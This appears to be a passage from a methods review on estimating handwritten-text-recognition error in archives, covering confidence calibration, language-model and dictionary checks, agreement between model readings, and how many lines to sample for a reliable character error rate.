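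All 336 true values are above 21%, so they include no case in which the recogniser worked well. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza also do not report testing the predictor on collections that were left out when they fitted it. Its error on a new collection could well be higher.

It is unclear whether the predictor works without the target's text. Visual divergence needs only images, but the researchers calculated textual divergence in two ways: from the target's own transcriptions, which an archive doesn't have, and from generic modern text in the target's language. They say the predictor needs no target labels, which is true only if it uses the generic text, but they don't specify which version the predictor uses.

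An archive that knows the language of its collection can calculate the generic version by counting the n-grams in the source's transcriptions and in a body of ordinary text in that language, then applying the same formula. The result is coarse because every English target, whether letters or court records, gets the same value for a given source. Printed editions from the right period would probably be a better substitute than modern captions, but nobody seems to have tested this.

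### Confidence and calibration

Most recognisers can attach a confidence score to each word or line. If the scores were well calibrated, an archive could estimate the error rate by averaging them, because words with an average confidence of 90% would be right 90% of the time.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is from this. The tester sorts the words into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of words that are right:

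ECE = the sum, over all bins b, of (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of words in bin b and n is the total. Suppose a recogniser reads 100 words. It gives 60 of them an average confidence of 95% and gets 48 right, or 80%. It gives the other 40 an average confidence of 60% and gets 22 right, or 55%. Then

ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11

or 11 percentage points. A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful scores. A recogniser that gives every word 70% and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't help anyone find the mistakes.

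Calculating ECE requires knowing which words are right, so an archive can't do it on an untranscribed collection. It would have to assume that calibration carries over from the training collection, and the factor analysis by Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza gives some reason to doubt that. Calibration error on new collections has a loading of 0.73 on a factor that mainly reflects calibration, so a model with misleading confidence scores on its own collection tends to have them elsewhere. The same error has a loading of 0.52 on the textual factor, which suggests that calibration gets worse as the text becomes less familiar. These loadings don't measure the size of the calibration errors.

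*On Calibration of Scene-Text Recognition Models* found that several models for reading text in photographs, such as street signs, were consistently overconfident. For attention-based decoders, correcting the confidence of single characters made the confidence of whole words less accurate.

The way a score is calculated also matters. *Confidence Prediction for Lexicon-Free OCR* (2018) found that the probability a CTC model gives to its reading is a poor guide to whether the reading is right. A better score compares the probabilities of the two best readings, p₁ and p₂:

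confidence = 1 − p₂ / p₁

If the best reading has a probability of 0.30 and the runner-up has 0.03, the confidence is 0.9. If the runner-up has 0.27 instead, the confidence is only 0.1, although the probability of the best reading is still 0.30.

A common way to correct confidence scores is temperature scaling, which divides the model's internal scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. Values of T above 1 make the model less confident. *Improving Automatic Text Recognition with Language Models in the PyLaia Open-Source Library* (2024) reports that temperature scaling significantly strengthened the correlation between confidence and accuracy. The best T was chosen using transcribed validation lines, so an archive would need a small transcribed sample to choose its own.

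### Dictionaries, language models and classifiers

Another approach is to check whether the output looks like real text. Ströbel and colleagues tested this on the mostly Latin letters of the Swiss reformer Heinrich Bullinger. They trained dozens of recognisers, many on very few lines, and ran them on 825 lines they had sampled from untranscribed scans and then transcribed. They compared each recogniser's CER with measures that need no transcription, such as the share of its output words that occur in a large body of Latin.

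That share ranked the recognisers in almost the same order as the CER did, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The correlation was 0.97 for sequences of seven characters, but pairs of characters were nearly useless, at 0.28. A measure based on BERT, a language model, reached 0.90. Seven of the ten measures ranked the best recogniser first.

This is good evidence that such measures can help choose between recognisers, at least those of that generation. It doesn't show that they can estimate the CER itself, because converting a share of known words into an error rate requires transcribed lines. The range of recognisers also made ranking easier, since some had been trained on only 30 lines.

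Dictionary checks work badly where spelling varies. Clérice notes that a corpus of Old French contains 36 forms of the word *cheval* (horse), and instead trained classifiers to sort lines into four bands of CER using only the recogniser's output. One of the best identified lines in the "good" band, below 10% CER, with a precision of 67% and a recall of 38%. It found 94% of the lines with a CER of 50% or more. A tool like this can pick out manuscripts that a recogniser can't read, but it can't be used to confirm that the rest were transcribed accurately.

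Vision-language models make these measures less reliable. A dictionary or language model would have rated Gemini 3.1 Pro's invented diagnosis highly. *A machine-readable catalogue of the Tsiolkovsky papers* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) identifies the measures' common weakness, which is that none of them compares the transcription with the page.

### Agreement between readings

*Consensus Entropy* (2025) proposes running several vision-language models on the same page and treating agreement as a sign of accuracy. *OCR-Quality* (2025) tested this idea on machine transcriptions that people had rated. Agreement had an F1 score (precision and recall combined, out of 100) of 48, compared with 36 to 40 for asking a single model to judge the quality. Neither method scored high enough to replace checking. Models can also agree on an error, as the three that Humphries compared sometimes did.

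Beskorovainyi used software readings of typed copies in place of transcriptions. The papers of the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky often include both a manuscript and a typed copy of it, and software reads typescript much more accurately than handwriting. Across 1,759 such pairs of pages, the readings of the manuscript and the typed copy agreed on a median of 37% of the words.

For 55 pairs, Beskorovainyi could check the method against a published edition. The median agreement was 35%, and the true median accuracy of the handwritten reading was 34%. The method also ranked pages fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlation rose to 0.92 on the 32 pairs where the edition closely matched the archive's copy.

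The check covers only two files, and the method may underestimate error elsewhere. It pairs pages by the similarity of their readings, so a manuscript page that the software read very badly may go unmatched and be left out. But the estimate comes from the collection itself, and it was precise enough to show that the readings could not be used to tell an author's revisions from the software's mistakes. Two versions of a work on spaceships shared 19% of their words, while two readings of a single page agreed on only 32%.

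### How many lines to transcribe

Random sampling avoids these assumptions because it measures the recogniser's error directly on the collection. Transcribing the sample is a modest task for one collection but not for a national library. Clérice calculates that even 100 lines from each of some 50,000 digitised manuscripts would come to five million lines.

Suppose an archive transcribes n lines of similar length, drawn at random from the whole collection. The 95% confidence interval for the CER is roughly the measured value plus or minus

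h = 1.96 · s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the CER from line to line. To reach a chosen margin h, the archive needs

n = (1.96 · s / h)²

If the true CER is 10%, each line has 40 characters, and errors are independent, then s is about 4.7 points. Real errors cluster in faded lines and difficult handwriting, so 10 points is a safer assumption for s. A margin of error of 2 points then requires about 96 lines, and a margin of 1 point requires about 384.

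These figures assume that each line comes from a different page. Lines on the same page share a writer, a pen and a scan, so each extra line adds less information. With m lines per page and a correlation of r between the errors of lines on the same page, the margin grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1) · r)

The table gives the margin in percentage points, assuming s = 10 and r = 0.2. An archive can replace these values with its own after the first few dozen lines.

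| Lines transcribed | 1 per page | 5 per page | 25 per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| 200 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.4 |

A sample of 100 lines from 100 pages gives a narrower interval than a sample of 400 lines from 16 pages. With as few as four pages, the true margin is wider than the formula gives, because four pages are too few to show how much pages differ.

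With a bootstrap, the archive doesn't need to estimate r. It randomly draws pages from its sample, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the sample contains, and then recalculates the CER. It does this 1,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026), a study of how much recognition error four tasks on Greek papyri can tolerate, uses this method and resamples whole documents rather than lines.

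A small random sample represents the average page but may miss a rare hand. If one clerk wrote 1% of the pages, a sample of 100 pages has a 37% chance of including none of that clerk's work. More than 350 of Bullinger's correspondents wrote to him only once, so no sample of practical size could cover them all. A single runaway line like Gemini 3 Flash's in *ATHAAR* would add about 100 points to the mean CER of a 100-line sample but barely move the median.

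The test lines must not be used for any tuning. Beskorovainyi separated handwriting from typescript with a threshold fitted to 19 labelled pages, and it classified all 19 correctly. On thousands of other pages, it was right only about 80% of the time. At that rate, the chance of getting 19 random pages right is 0.8¹⁹, or 1.4%, so the perfect score came largely from fitting and testing on the same pages.

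The label-free signals can make a sample more useful. An archive could divide its pages by how well two recognisers agree, then sample lines from each group. Suppose that pages with high agreement hold 80% of the text and have a CER of 4%, and the rest have a CER of 25%. The collection's CER is then

0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 25 = 8.2%

and the archive can release the first group for searching while it transcribes pages from the second for fine-tuning.
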